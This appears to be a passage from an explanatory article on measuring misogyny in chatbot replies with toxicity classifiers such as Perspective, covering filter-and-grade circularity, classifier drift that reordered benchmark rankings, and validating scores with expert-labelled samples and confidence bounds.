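| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A baseline for comparing other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in social science research | 50 |
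| Filtering training data | 29 |

Using the same classifier to filter a model's training data and then to grade the model is circular. Suppose a collection contains 100 misogynist posts in plain English and 100 in coded words, and the filter catches 80% of the plain posts and 10% of the coded ones. That leaves 20 plain posts and 90 coded ones, a 45% fall in misogynist posts. Suppose also that models trained on the unfiltered and filtered collections each write as many new posts of each kind as their training data contained. If the classifier catches these at the same rates, it will flag 90 of the first model's posts and 25 of the second's, an apparent fall of 72%.

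Filtering has also made the classifier less suitable for grading. The classifier caught 45% of the misogyny in the original collection but would catch only 23% of what is left. A model that reproduced the remaining mix would resemble model B.

This calculation probably exaggerates the effect. A real filter would also remove coded words that appear beside ordinary insults. Developers then train chatbots in other ways, and the output needn't have the same mix as the training data.

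Perspective itself changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. They report that the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, though their counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) show a 46% drop. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

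Researchers rescored text from 37 language models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time and had been running for only about six months. The share of text rated toxic changed for only 13 models, but this caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic, although its text was the same.

An update that taught a classifier incel slang could have the same effect. If the classifier's catch rate for model B rose from 25% to 80%, model B's score would jump from 2.9% to 7.3%. Anyone comparing the two scores would think the chatbot had become much more misogynist.

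### How to validate a misogyny score

To trust its score, a team needs people who know incel slang to label some of the chatbot's replies. These people need to see the user's message but not the classifier's result. They also need to read replies the classifier didn't flag, because flagged replies can reveal only false positives, not misogyny the classifier missed.

Suppose a classifier flags 300 of a chatbot's 10,000 replies. The experts label all of those and a random tenth of the rest:

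| | Replies | Labelled | Misogynist among the labelled | Estimated misogynist in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| **Not flagged** | 9,700 | 970 | 12 | 120 |

Each of the 12 misses represents ten replies, so the classifier missed about 120 misogynist replies. Adding the 200 it caught gives a total of about 320, a true rate of 3.2%. The classifier therefore caught 62.5% of the misogynist replies, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. A team that forgot to multiply the misses by ten would divide 200 by 212 and conclude that the classifier had caught 94%.

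Because these labels come from the chatbot's own replies, they give its misogyny rate directly. The correction formula becomes useful when the team scores more replies from the same chatbot to similar prompts.

#### What zero misses can prove

Experts can find no misses in a sample even when the classifier has missed some misogynist replies. Suppose they had read only 300 unflagged replies and found nothing misogynist. If 1% of all unflagged replies were misogynist, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result would therefore still be compatible with just under 1% of unflagged replies being misogynist.

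Here the miss rate is the share of unflagged replies that are misogynist. At a miss rate of 1%, 97 of the 9,700 unflagged replies would be misogynist. If the classifier had correctly flagged 200 replies, it could still have missed 97 of 297 misogynist replies, or about a third. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 0.1%, the experts would have to read about 3,000 unflagged replies without finding a misogynist one.

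A team can save some of this work by labeling a larger share of the unflagged replies where misses are likely, such as those that contain incel terms or respond to a misogynist message, and a smaller random share of the rest. Each label then needs a weight that reflects the reply's chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends this weighting because error rates from a convenient sample can be wrong when some content is harder to classify.

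#### Error rates for each model and type of language

The team should repeat the procedure for every chatbot it compares and report errors separately for plain insults, coded words, politely stated doctrine and agreement, and replies that quote or explain misogyny. With only a single average, readers could miss that a classifier catches nearly all the insults but almost none of the polite agreement.

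A glossary or newer training data might reduce the misses on coded words but not those on polite agreement, so reporting the two separately would also help show what to fix.

#### What to publish

Fiedler recommends that researchers say whether a score is raw or corrected and publish the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals. If the error rates differ clearly between models, researchers should weaken their claims about which model is better. They should not choose the correction that gives the most favourable result.

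Readers also need to know the threshold, the classifier's version and the date of scoring. For an LLM judge, Hartmann and colleagues say readers also need its settings and full instructions. They recommend that, once Perspective closes, researchers use human labels where possible, or open models whose versions stay fixed. They have also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare new classifiers with it.

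Pozzobon and colleagues suggest a further safeguard for benchmarks that add models over time: the organisers rescore a fixed set of texts with each addition. If those scores change, the classifier has changed, and the organisers have to rescore every earlier model before comparing it with the new one. For a misogyny benchmark, the fixed set should include coded words and polite agreement, because a set of familiar insults might not reveal that the classifier had learned new slang.
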